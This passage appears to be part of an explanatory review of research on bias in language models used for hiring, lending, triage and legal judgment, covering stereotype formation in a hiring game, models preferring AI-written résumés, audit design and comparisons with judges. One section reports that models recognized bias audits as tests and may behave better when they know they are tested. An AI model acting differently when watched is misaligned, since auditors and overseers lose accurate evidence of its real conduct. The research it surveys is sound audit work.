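The models did worse than people in a direct comparison, in which both played the same game under the same scoring. The human figure comes from 200 online participants in the United States, not from hiring managers. Tech Brew describes how one chance result could influence a model. After learning that a hire had not made a good doctor, the model avoided hiring members of that person's group as doctors and gave them jobs as janitors instead.

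If the models had brought these stereotypes from their training data, the same groups should have received the same jobs in every game. Instead, assignments varied between games about as much as they did between human participants. Wu and colleagues also asked models for single recommendations, with no earlier results to learn from. The index for these recommendations ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which the researchers consider low because random assignment scores 0.25.

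That comparison is too lenient. The check pooled 400 choices per model, so a model that picked the groups about equally often would get an index of only about 0.02 by chance. Some models may therefore have started with slight associations between the invented names and the jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index in this check when it answered directly, and its assignments also varied least between games, so chance may not fully explain its score of 1.79.

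### Newer models and standard benchmarks

The newer and larger models in each family stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, which tests whether answers rely on familiar stereotypes, tended to stratify more in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results, which in this game means reading too much into chance results.

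The older models' low scores don't necessarily show fairness. Claude 3 Haiku's index must have been about 0.22 or less, no higher than random assignment, so the model may have made little use of the results. The index also ignores how many jobs each group gets. If a model gave Tufas ten jobs in every class and hired nobody else, the index for Tufas would be 0. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the trend may not have continued.

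### Attempts to reduce the effect

Most of the changes Wu and colleagues tried made little difference. Asking models to reason before answering usually lowered the index a little. Making their word choices more random produced no significant improvement in three of the four models tested. The effect also appeared when models had to resettle refugees or assign military conscripts, with average indexes of 1.13 and 1.26, even though these versions awarded no points.

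When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, models tried more groups. They then tested GPT-4o, which stratified least in that version, with more realistic success rates of 6% to 87%, depending on the job. Its stratification index rose to 0.82 when it answered directly and to 0.60 when it reasoned first. Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, did not consistently reduce stratification.

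Rewarding exploration worked much better. The model received a bonus of

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in the same job class),

so the first Tufa in a class earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Almost all the models then stratified less than random assignment, and less than people who received the same bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main exception.

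The bonus could be worth as much as a successful hire, so it changed the models' goal. It did not make their estimates about the groups more accurate. When each group really was suited to a different class of jobs, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. An employer who used it would also have to consider group membership in every decision, which is disparate treatment.

### How far the game resembles hiring

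Real employers wait months to learn whether someone was a good hire, and the answer is rarely a clear yes or no. A model that screens each application in a separate conversation gets no information about the outcome, so it cannot form a stereotype in this way. The risk is greater for an AI agent that keeps notes on past hires or a model that a developer regularly retrains on data about those hires.

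Real applications also contain far more information. When Wu and colleagues added each refugee's age and education, the index fell by 0.70 on average, and most models came close to random assignment, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at around 0.7. Adding hair color and tattoo shape instead lowered it by only 0.42 on average, so relevant information helps more. Résumés contain a lot of relevant information, which should weaken the effect further.

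Applicants also don't usually come with group labels, one from each group. But a model that retains past outcomes could generalize from any recurring detail, such as a college or a former employer, and rate an applicant lower because an earlier graduate of the same college failed. The game did not test whether models do this.

The researchers also replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had indexes of 1.21 to 1.52, but unlike with the invented groups, the same groups tended to get the same jobs in every game. The models were mostly repeating familiar stereotypes, so their training data did matter here. Accidents probably matter most for groups that a model has no fixed expectations about.

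In another version, the groups differed slightly, with success rates of 75% to 90% depending on the job. After 80 hires, the same two models named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Wu and colleagues blame a lack of exploration, but trying every group equally often would have given only five results per group in each job class, too few to reliably detect differences of 5 to 15 percentage points.

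### Decision-makers who share their results

Employers who learn separately will come to favor different groups by accident. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) tested what happens when employers pool their results. Ten decision-makers repeatedly hired from ten equally good groups, and either learned alone or saw everyone's choices and outcomes. Gao and Bai ran the experiment with simulated learners that used Thompson sampling, with GPT-4o agents and with 2,000 people.

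Sharing results made hiring less equal in all three cases. GPT-4o agents that learned alone gave each group 5% to 15% of the jobs overall, but those that shared results gave about 80% to a single group. Entropy fell by 58% for the GPT-4o agents and by 49% for people. The agents played 200 rounds and received prepared summaries of the results, while people played 50 rounds, so the larger drop for the agents is weak evidence that AI is worse.

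Sharing also helped decision-makers find the better group sooner when one group really was better, raising their earnings by 2% for the simulated learners, 5% for GPT-4o and 17% for people. An employer cannot know in advance whether one group really is better. The results suggest that a vendor that pooled hiring outcomes from all its customers could spread the effect of one early chance result to all of them.

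Guo and Xu (2026) report in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* that interacting AI agents also form stereotypes. This evidence is weaker because the agents judged numbered individuals rather than members of groups, and because language models did part of the scoring.

### Models that prefer their own résumés

A model can also favor applicants because of how their résumés are written. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Nine models each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and picked the stronger candidate. The models compared only the summaries, so the test does not show how they judge complete résumés.

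Each model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the human's. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, six of the nine models scored between 67 and 82 points. GPT-4o's score of 82 means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. The two smallest models had little or no preference.

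Part of this preference may be reasonable. One applicant's summary mentioned a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4-turbo's version listed a degree, two languages and top customer satisfaction ratings. The adjustments may not fully account for such differences. But models also tended to prefer their own version when they had only polished the applicant's summary, and sometimes when human raters thought the original was better. The comparison with human ratings is limited because it used only 18 raters, recruited online.

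The models' preference for their own writing over another model's was much weaker. After the adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. So much of the effect seems to be a preference for AI-written text in general, and an applicant might get most of the advantage from any capable model.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Each pool had two résumés for each of five candidates, one with the candidate's own summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model chose four of the ten résumés. An unbiased model would choose two of each kind on average. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with the candidate's own, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business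 jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

If these figures are ratios, AI-written résumés took 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere the researchers use "more likely" for a difference in percentage points. If they do so here, AI-written résumés took 2.6 to 3.5 places.

Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé reduced Llama 3.3 70B's preference from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Letting the two smallest models vote alongside the main one reduced the preference to between 23 and 30 points in all three models tested. The voting may work partly by adding randomness. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would halve any preference, but would also make the panel worse at recognizing the better candidate.

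Applicants who write their own résumés lose out, whether they do so by choice or because they lack access to a good model. Xu and colleagues warn that access may differ by income and language. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B write their résumés with the screening model, which shortlists 64% of applicants who used it and 40% of those who didn't. It then shortlists 54% of group A and 47% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.87, even if the groups are equally qualified. A paired audit that changed only the names would miss this disparity because the model is responding to the writing.

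Human recruiters may also reward polished writing. Xu and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic help with résumés increased hiring. Their experiment did not include recruiters, so it cannot show whether recruiters would give AI-written résumés a smaller advantage than AI does. In *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), the researchers propose that employers disclose when AI screens résumés and that outside auditors test whether the AI favors its own writing.

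## How the design of a test changes its verdict

Paired audits of similar models often reach different results. Several recent audits found a slight preference for Black applicants where an older model had favored White ones, while others found penalties for minority applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that such contradictions appear even among audits in which models scored applications one at a time. Those audits also used different models, applications, group cues and measures, so comparing them cannot show which choice changed the results. Studies that change one choice and hold the rest constant are more informative.

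### Names, labels and dialect

The way a prompt signals race can reverse a test's verdict. In the best-known example, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues showed language models tweets in African American English and Standard American English and asked what the writers were like. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), the models were more likely to associate writers of African American English with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy." They also suggested less prestigious jobs for these writers. When a prompt stated a person's race outright, the models judged Black people more favorably. Post-training may have taught the models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, while dialect may still have triggered associations from pre-training.

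Kondapally and colleagues tested whether models rate dialects differently when comparing them side by side. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, which paid workers had rewritten in Standard American English with the same meaning. Three post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models gave the African American English versions worse ratings when they rated one tweet at a time, and the gap widened when they rated both versions together. The gap widened less consistently in other versions of Llama when the prompt did not name the dialect.

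Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. This may not contradict the 2024 result, because the two studies used different labels. Hofmann and colleagues stated the person's race, while the later study named the dialect and left the text in that dialect. Part of the later gap may also reflect formality, because a tweet rewritten in standard English could reasonably score higher for "sophistication" whoever wrote it.

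The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it rated them side by side. A developer who tested the retrained model only on single tweets would overestimate how much the training had helped.

### Associations and decisions

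A model can also pass a direct test of prejudice and fail an indirect one. GPT-4 did so in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When a question did not contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time instead of guessing from a stereotype. The researchers then gave it a list of words and told it to write "black" or "white" next to each. In one response it put "white" next to all eight positive words, such as "marvelous" and "joyful," and "black" next to all eight negative ones. Across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts, the associations followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

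A second test measured the models' decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. The models' decisions again followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes on average, though less strongly than their word associations did. Both tests force the model to divide things between two groups, so a slight leaning affects the result more than it would if the model could treat the groups alike. In the job test, the model also wrote the profiles, so the candidates may have differed in more than their names.

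These results do not settle Altman's early claim that GPT-4 had less implicit bias than people, because the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) avoided that problem by giving people and three older models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku) the same task, which was to respond to a cue word with the first three words that came to mind. There were about 12,000 cue words, and people and each model received every one 100 times.

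The researchers built one network for each model and one for people, linking cues to responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses. To measure an association, they assigned a quantity called activation to one word, such as "woman." At each step, every activated word kept half of its activation and passed the rest to its neighbors in proportion to the strength of the links. If "doctor" ended with 0.3 units when activation started at "man" and 0.2 when it started at "woman," the network associated doctors more with men.

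People had stronger gender stereotypes than any of the three models. On religion, people were less biased than any model, as measured by how much the positivity of associations varied between religious groups. The models associated Muslims with more positive words than people did, and Buddhists with less positive ones. On ethnicity, people were at least about as biased as the models. On sexual orientation, people showed almost no bias and all three models showed some. Whether the models were "less biased than humans" thus depended on the group. The human network also had about five times as many links as Haiku's, which may affect the comparison.

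A model's associations don't necessarily determine its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured both in eight newer models using Chilean surnames, some of which signal an elite background. Asked to divide 100 points of probability among possible schools and universities, the models gave high-status institutions 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. They then scored identical candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid under both kinds of surname. In five models, the surname changed the scores by demonstrably less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the other three, the effect was too uncertain to classify or close to that limit.

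Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger gaps in decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight models the true correlation could be much higher or below zero. The profiles also contained four kinds of relevant evidence about each candidate. A stereotype can influence decisions more in Bai and colleagues' job test, which provided little else to decide on.

### Scoring one applicant or choosing between two

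A forced choice can also reveal a preference that barely shows in separate scores. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) had 22 models compare two CVs for the same job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so any difference in quality between the CVs canceled out. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. When the same models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher on average.

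Rounding may account for some of this. If a model would give two CVs about 8 points each, a slight preference for women will rarely change either score, but it can determine which CV the model picks. The same underlying preference could therefore produce both results. An employer who uses a model to score applicants and interviews everyone above a cutoff might see almost no gender gap, while one who has it choose one applicant from each pair would see a substantial gap.

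Rozado's experiment also shows how easily a preference for a label can look like a preference for a group. In one version, every man was "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B," and several models slightly favored Candidate A. The models could not see the candidates' gender, so they were responding to the letter. When Rozado gave each label equally often to men and women, the models chose men and women equally often. Most models also favored whichever CV came first in the prompt. Swapping the names cancels this effect in an audit, but a real employer usually lists applicants only once.

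Scoring applications separately can still reveal gaps if the sample is large enough. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés. It gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. An audit that reported only one average for women and another for Black applicants could miss this pattern, because higher scores for Black women might offset the lower scores for Black men. The wording of the request can also matter. In a 2024 study by a different team, led by Haozhe An, acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a hiring prompt.

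The verdict can even depend on which of a model's answers the researchers examine. In Keita and colleagues' own experiment, models estimated higher salaries for male versions of the same résumés but were only slightly more likely to recommend management jobs for men. The models' written recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive, largely because they repeated descriptions the researchers had put in the résumés.

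### A direct test of format

Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test whether a question's format can reverse the result. Earlier in 2026, Lukk had reported such a reversal when models allocated charitable aid. The models favored minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side.

The new audit used 12 fictitious profiles in each of three fields: résumés for hiring, credit files for lending and emergency cases for medical triage. Each profile appeared under 40 names, which signaled White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in sets of four. The researchers made 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up tests.

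The main ranking test used four applications of different quality to make its purpose less obvious. The researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list. Any advantage from quality or position canceled out across the sets. The models could also give applications equal ranks.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in three fields and three formats. Even if names had no effect, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), so the researchers used the stricter Benjamini-Hochberg correction. If only one comparison stands out, its *p*-value must be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction.

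The table shows the results for Black applicants compared with White ones. Positive numbers favor Black applicants, and the ranking figure includes data the researchers collected later.

| Task | Estimated gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Rating, lending | +0.045 points | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Rating, triage | +0.003 points | −0.015 to +0.021 |
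| Ranking, hiring | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |
| Yes or no, hiring | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |

A gap that fails the correction may still be real. The lending gap is three times its standard error, which would be fairly strong evidence if it were the only comparison. Together with the hiring result, it suggests that these models slightly favor Black names when they rate applications, by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. In a small hiring follow-up, two models showed a gap of 0.075 points without reasoning and 0.009 points when they reasoned before answering.

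### Whether the test could have found a gap

An audit may find nothing because it is too insensitive. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and repeated their analysis. They estimated the planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48 and the gap of 0.25 at 0.19. They estimated the gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The method can reliably detect large gaps, but not gaps as small as those in the charity study.

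An equivalence test gives better evidence about small gaps. Researchers choose a size that would matter, then check whether the data rule out a gap that large. The ones in the charity study set the limits here: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For Black applicants in the hiring rankings, the estimated gap was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027. The far end of the 90% range, which this test uses, is

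0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052 positions.

The data rule out a gap as large as the limit, since 0.052 is below 0.067. For ratings in hiring, the corresponding figure is 0.084 points, just under the limit of 0.090. The original ranking sample was too small to rule out a gap as large as the limit. The researchers added 600 sets of applications after seeing the first result and reported this extension separately from the planned comparisons.

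A rerun of the original charity materials on the five models produced gaps in the same direction as before, but both could have been due to chance. Something about those materials may produce the reversal, although the experiment does not show what.

### Models that recognize a test

When four applications were identical except for names that signaled different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The ties were therefore not specific to race, and they don't show that the models recognized a bias test and hid their preferences. The instructions allowed ties, and equal ranks are a sensible answer to identical applications.

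The models usually recognized these sets as tests. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of the identical sets with different racial cues as tests of fairness or bias, along with 89% of those with different hobbies or neighborhoods, but only 2% of the sets of varying quality.

This measurement also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they offered a list of possible purposes that included a test of bias, the models chose it for 70% of the sets of varying quality. They chose it for 74% of similar sets in which all four names signaled the same race and gender, so the list seems to have suggested the answer. The open question probably gives too low a figure, since a model may not mention everything it could recognize.

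A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the hiring process. The models then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

### List position and a mistake in the audit

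The first application on the list gained an average of 0.11 positions, or one place in about one set out of nine. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings. The difference could be due to chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran do not show that position matters more than race. But in an audit that always listed White applicants first, the effect of order could look like a racial preference.

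The study also includes a faulty comparison, in which the test's schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. Under one rewording of the rating instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names averaged 3.43, which looks like a large penalty for Black names. Under the original wording, the same two groups of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39. The gap was about the same, so the new wording had not caused it. When the researchers redistributed the names evenly, the gap disappeared.

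### What the null result excludes

The study's firmest conclusions are about Black applicants. For these models and profiles, it rules out rating gaps of 0.090 points or more in all three fields, and a gap in hiring rankings of 0.067 positions or more. In lending and triage, the ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so smaller gaps remain possible. The ranking limit comes from a penalty against Asian claimants in the charity study, but the equivalence test covers only Black applicants.

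The yes-or-no result is the easiest to compare with field experiments on people. Its 95% range excludes a penalty for Black names of more than half a percentage point, whereas the large US employers that Kline and colleagues studied had an average gap of 2.1 points. But the models and the employers judged different applications. If a model found most of the 12 résumés clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, changing the name would rarely change its answer. A pool with more borderline applicants might show a larger gap.

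Vohra and Ravikiran also used only names as cues, so dialect, photographs or stated race might produce different results. Most of their models answered without reasoning first. All of them could give equal ranks, whereas Rozado's models had to pick a winner and Lukk's reversal may depend on forcing an order. Vohra and Ravikiran's study therefore does not contradict either result.

### When the top answer decides

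A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but software often acts only on the most probable one. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 51% for every applicant in group A and 49% for every applicant in group B. If the software picks answers at random according to those probabilities, it approves about 51% of group A and 49% of group B. If it always takes the most probable answer, it approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

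The effect is this extreme only because every applicant is on the borderline. The table compares this pool with two others in which group A has the same 2-point advantage in probability.

| Probability of approval | Gap when answers are random | Gap when the top answer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 51% in A, 49% in B | 2 points | 100 points |
| Evenly spread from 0% to 100% | 2 points | About 2 points |
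| 91% in A, 89% in B | 2 points | 0 |

The gap in decisions depends on how many applicants have a probability close enough to 50% for their group to change the answer. An audit that reports average probabilities can therefore overstate or understate that gap.

This problem matters in practice because of decision models, a kind of language model that became widely available in late 2026. They return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and software acts on the result. Havinga (2026) tested six of them in *When the Top Answer Decides*. In one task, the models had to guess whether a girl or a boy had written a child's phrase with no clue to gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59% relative to "boy," but "girl" was its top answer in 89% of the cases where it picked one of the two. When "can't tell" was an option, the model chose it for every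 such phrase.

The effect was much smaller in more realistic decisions about loans, visas and medical treatment. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher chance of a favorable answer, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Changing the person in the case from a man to a woman changed 1% to 3.5% of the top answers. Few of these cases can have been borderline, so the results resemble the second and third rows of the table more than the first.

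Random variation can also hide a gap or look like one. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models score 572 CVs seven times without changing anything. They averaged the scores to find the five best candidates in each pool, then measured what share of them a typical single run missed. The share was 29.6% for GPT-6 Luna, 18.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 2.9% for Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI.

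Adding a name or a demographic label to a CV removed between 3.7% and 14.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five candidates from the shortlist. Simply running the model again removed a larger share, so these figures don't by themselves show discrimination. Jev showed many statistically significant differences between groups, all under 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. The two GPT models showed no significant differences in scores, partly because their answers varied more. Counting significant results would make Jev look the most biased of the three, even though its gaps were tiny and its shortlists were the most stable.

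### What developers report

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is the bias test that appears most often in these comparisons. Its questions describe two people from different groups. In an invented example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to order a taxi with a phone app, and the question is which of them is struggling. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In another version, the grandson could not find the right button, so the right answer is the grandson, contrary to the stereotype.

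The usual bias score for questions without enough information combines how often a model guesses with the direction of its guesses:

bias score = share of questions on which it names a person × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1).

Suppose one model names a person in only 2% of cases but follows the stereotype every time it does. Its score is 0.02 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.02. A second model always names a person and follows the stereotype 51% of the time. It gets the same score, 1 × (2 × 0.51 − 1) = 0.02, even though its answers have almost no slant.

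Discarding uncertain answers can make this problem worse. Makers of decision models advise that software act only on confident answers, and Havinga applied one maker's suggested threshold to BBQ's gender questions. IBM's granite-switch named a person without evidence 347 times, and 76% of those answers fit the stereotype. The threshold removed 135 of the 347, and 85% of the rest were stereotyped. Perplexity's model gave 43 such answers, of which 81% were stereotyped. The threshold left 16, all of them stereotyped. It still reduced the total number of stereotyped answers from both models.

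Anthropic still publishes BBQ results for its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, includes BBQ alongside tests of political even-handedness and election integrity. The card's summary describes the overall safety results as mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. By contrast, Havinga found no bias measurements in the documents that accompanied decision models.

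A high score on BBQ means a model rarely relies on familiar stereotypes when the evidence is incomplete. It does not measure how the model would choose between two qualified applicants. In the hiring game, models that scored higher on BBQ tended to form stronger new stereotypes.

A high score also measures agreement with an answer key. Comparing the AI with people would require giving people the same test, and their results would depend heavily on the instructions. Someone who has just read that "can't tell" is an acceptable answer may guess less often than a manager who has to decide by the end of the day.

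## People and models judging the same cases

Most of the audits described so far tested only models. Some researchers instead take an experiment that others have already run on judges or doctors and give the same material to a model.

### A war crimes appeal

In 2016, Spamann and Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities against civilians. The judges had to decide whether a conviction required that he had directed his support specifically at the crimes. Each judge received one precedent (an earlier ruling on the same question), which favored either upholding or overturning the conviction. The general was described as either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the court and showed no remorse.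 His character had no obvious bearing on the legal question. The researchers later gave the same case to 91 law students.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the four versions 25 times with GPT-4o. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences between the groups.

| Precedent favors | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
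| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, with a 95% range of 8 to 61 points. Nearly all of this effect comes from the first two rows, which each represent only about eight judges. Three of the 31 judges voted to overturn the conviction while giving reasons for upholding it, and a few such mistakes could noticeably change the result in so small a sample. The sympathetic general was always a Croat and the unsympathetic one always a Serb, so attitudes toward the two nationalities may have affected the votes.

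Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, but precedent did. The model upheld 98% of convictions when precedent favored upholding them and 76% when precedent favored overturning them. Precedent affected the students more, with 92% and 60% upheld. GPT-4o may have upheld most convictions even against precedent because it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold them.

Judges, students and GPT-4o all left sympathy out of their written reasons. Posner and Saran suggest that this omission helps explain the model's behavior. A model learns about judging from opinions and textbooks, which describe judges as applying the law, so it may never encounter the influences that judges do not disclose.

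The effect of sympathy on the model's decisions also depended on its instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it still did not favor the sympathetic general, and precedent no longer affected its decisions. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic, whereas sympathy had the opposite effect on the judges.

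The researchers repeated the experiment with six newer models, each at two levels of randomness. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions changed with precedent but not with sympathy. Its rates differed from the judges' by about 59 points on average and from the students' by 33. A model that always followed precedent would differ by similar amounts. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic general at both levels of randomness, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one level.

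The differences between models more likely come from the models themselves than from how GPT-4o received the documents. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it could not process the longest documents and relied on summaries of them. But they also report that the cues about the general's character appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

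### A car accident and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a dispute more ordinary for a US judge than a war crimes appeal. Klerman and Spamann had already given the case to 61 federal judges. A passenger is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the case presents it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

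Which state's law applies depends on where the judge sits. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, the judge applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's looser standard, the judge applies the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the friends lived, where the accident happened, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

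GPT-5 chose the law that the researchers considered correct in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions. The judges did so 52% of the time, matching GPT-5 in two versions and doing worse in the other six. More of the judges happened to receive versions in which judges did badly, so their figure rises to 61% if each version counts equally, as it does for GPT-5.

The judges' departures from the expected answer followed a pattern. The table shows the share of judges who chose the expected law, calculated from the published results with each version weighted equally.

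| | Expected law gives full damages | Expected law caps damages |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 88% | 67% |
| South Dakota's standard | 64% | 26% |

Judges seem to have avoided the cap, especially when the law left them room to. Averaged over the two states, they chose the expected law 30 percentage points less often when it capped damages, although the 95% range just includes zero. Posner and Saran interpret this as judges wanting an injured person to be fully compensated. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

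Other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, chose the expected law in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4o and two Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the friends' home state in every case, including those in Wyoming, where the rule required the other state's law.

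### Why the judges' response to sympathy differed

Neither the judges nor any of the models in the accident case showed a statistically significant response to sympathy. The evidence is firm for GPT-5, whose 200 answers all followed the expected law whichever person was more sympathetic. It is much weaker for the judges. They applied the cap, which helps the driver, about 46% of the time when the driver was more sympathetic and 24% of the time when the passenger was, a gap of about 21 points with a 95% range from −9 to 52.

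The war crimes experiment's estimate of 35 points is well inside that range, so chance alone could explain why only one of the two experiments found a clear effect. Differences between the cases could also matter. A judge might take a general's remorse as a hint about what he had intended, which would make his character partly relevant. In the accident case, the passenger's injuries were severe in every version and may have moved judges more than either person's character did.

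### Whether strict rule-following is fair

These results fit Amodei's hope that AI could apply legal standards in a repeatable way. Posner and Saran hesitate to call the models better judges, for reasons that concern what fairness means.

The gap between judges and GPT-5 depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centered. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment had all taken place there. Posner and Saran doubt that such a decision is wrong. If it isn't, the gap is smaller, but some of it remains because judges also departed from Wyoming's fixed rule in about a quarter of cases.

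Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands, while legal realists think good judges sometimes depart from it to avoid an unjust result. The cap illustrates the realist view. Kansas's supreme court struck it down in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment, so the judges who avoided it had anticipated a change in the law. A model that always applies current rules would apply the unjust ones too, an objection Dominguez Braswell raised with *Brown v. Board of Education*.

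Formalists can reply that a judge who is free to depart from the law for good reasons may also do so for bad ones. They would say, for example, that many of New York's bail judges undermined the law by considering the seriousness of the charge, which state law did not allow. Posner and Saran cite this as part of the reason the algorithm outperformed the judges in the simulation described earlier. Realists would say the judges kept the law from producing results that the public would not accept.

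Posner and Saran also argue that because GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as students did, calling it a better judge would imply that students are better judges than professionals. But students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be less swayed by a defendant's character, since years of judging might teach bad habits as well as good judgment.

The dispute is easier to settle for some departures than for others. A judge could publicly defend a dislike of arbitrary caps, which would benefit any badly injured plaintiff. Leniency toward a more likable defendant is harder to defend, and the judges who showed it did not mention it, so the losing side would have had nothing to challenge. A perfect score shows that a model is consistent and resists one irrelevant influence. Neither experiment varied race or sex, so the same model could still treat racial groups differently where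 the law calls for judgment.

### Victims and prestige

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) compared five models' answers with results from earlier research on people. The comparison is looser than Posner and Saran's because Liu altered the original cases to keep the models from recognizing them, and collected only about ten answers per model for each version.

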